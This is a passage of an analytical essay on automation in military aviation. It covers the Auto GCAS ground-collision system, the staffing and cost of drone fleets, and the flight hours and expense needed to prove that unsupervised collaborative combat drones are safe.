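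These were test pilots who had watched the system work, so squadron pilots might have been warier. Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots might fly more recklessly if they expected the system to save them, which would cancel out some of its benefit.

Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older. In one case a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre, and the system began pulling the jet up before he came round. A rescue like this is easier to believe than most claims about prevented accidents, because the flight data show the jet heading for the ground with nobody flying it. There appears to be no public count of how often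 the system has pulled up needlessly in ordinary service.

### Why the success doesn't transfer easily

Auto GCAS has a much simpler job than an AI that chooses targets. The ground stays still, engineers have mapped it, and physics determines whether the jet can still avoid it. There is one right response, and the pilot would almost always agree with it afterwards. The F-22 pilot's drone has to identify an unknown contact that may be deceiving it, and the right response depends on the mission.

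Testers could also create the dangerous situation whenever they wanted. During development, Auto GCAS pulled up 1,670 times in 103 flights, an average of 16 per flight, without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That many trials is enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about once in 550 attempts in similar conditions. Testers can also show a drone 1,670 contacts, but they can't be sure that the contacts resemble what an enemy will do. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS as well as its map, so even this system has a dependency that an enemy could exploit.

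Development took 30 years, partly because the work had little funding or priority for much of that time, and it is still going on. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) reported that the Air Force was expanding and upgrading the F-16 version.

With Auto GCAS, the pilot flies the jet, and the software takes over for a few seconds when she is no longer flying it safely. This supports giving software the decisions that a person is too slow to make, including in a CCA, but not removing the person from the rest of the flight.

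### Crews, links and aircraft

An aircraft with no pilot aboard can still need many people. Nullmeyer and colleagues quote an Air Force description of a Predator system as four aircraft, a ground station, a satellite link and about 55 people to keep it operating around the clock on deployment. That is nearly 14 people per aircraft. Suppose one Predator is in the air at a time and two people control it during each eight-hour shift. Replacing them with software would remove six of the 55 people and leave the rest, including the mechanics and communications staff.

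The aircraft was also only part of the price. According to Williams, a Predator cost $2.4 million without its sensors in 2003, but a system of four cost $26.5 million, so the aircraft accounted for only 36 per cent of the total. For the Reaper the figures were $6 million and $47 million, or 51 per cent. The rest paid for things such as sensors, ground equipment and communications links. These prices are too old to use for a CCA, which a pilot can command from a fighter without a Predator-style ground station. But any comparison that counts only the aircraft will make drones look cheaper than they are.

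Automation can also move work instead of eliminating it. The Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, flew a preprogrammed route from takeoff to landing while its crew mostly monitored it. According to an accident report from 2000, quoted by Williams, planning began up to 270 days before a flight, and writing and checking the mission plan took three to five weeks. In the accident, a bug in the planning software had entered a taxi speed of 155 knots without the crew's knowledge, and the drone ran off the runway. A CCA should need far less planning because its mission software can work out the route, but someone still has to set and check the software's limits.

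A CCA should cost much less than a crewed fighter. As Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall spoke of a price between a quarter and a third of an F-35's, though this was a goal, not a contract price. At a lower price, the Air Force can afford to lose more aircraft. Suppose a CCA costs $25 million and a crewed fighter $100 million. Losing one fighter per 100,000 flight hours would cost $1,000 an hour. Losing four CCAs in the same number of hours would cost the same, and no pilot would be aboard any of them.

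Accidents are only a small part of the cost, however. Task & Purpose quotes a range of $5,000 to $40,000 an hour for flying fighter jets. Fighter pilots must fly regularly to stay in practice, and software doesn't have to, so the largest peacetime saving may come from leaving the drones on the ground. Supervision reduces this saving because pilots need to practise it. If a pilot practised with two real CCAs for 50 hours a year, and each cost $10,000 an hour to fly, the drones would add $1 million a year to the cost of flying her own jet. Simulators would cost much less, but pilots can learn the wrong lesson in them, as the Eglin crash showed. Ending supervision would save the money spent on this practice, but the Air Force would still need the fighter and its pilot.

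### What proof would cost

Ending supervision is cheaper only if the savings exceed the cost of the extra testing that an unsupervised drone needs. By one Air Force estimate, Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft for each dollar spent, but that estimate covered one well-defined function on jets the service already owned.

Proving a low accident rate for a whole aircraft is much harder. To show with 95 per cent confidence that CCAs have fewer than one serious accident per 100,000 hours, the Air Force would have to fly them for about 300,000 hours without one. At $5,000 an hour, that would cost $1.5 billion. A fleet of 500 CCAs, each flying 100 hours a year, would take six years to fly those hours, and an important software update during that time could make some of the earlier hours irrelevant.

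Finding out whether supervision helps would take even more flying. Suppose supervised CCAs have two serious accidents per 100,000 hours and unsupervised ones have three. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the Air Force would need to fly almost 4 million hours with each arrangement. Its entire Reaper fleet had flown about 1.4 million hours by 2017.

Nobody can make this comparison from public data, because no air force has published accident rates for the same combat drone with and without a supervisor. Public data also don't show how often a CCA and a fighter pilot would each attack the wrong aircraft on the same mission. A fair cost comparison would need the lifetime cost of a CCA, including support staff, data links, software updates and testing, as well as the number of CCAs needed to do the work of one crewed fighter. If it takes four $25 million drones to replace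 one $100 million jet, the purchase cost is the same.
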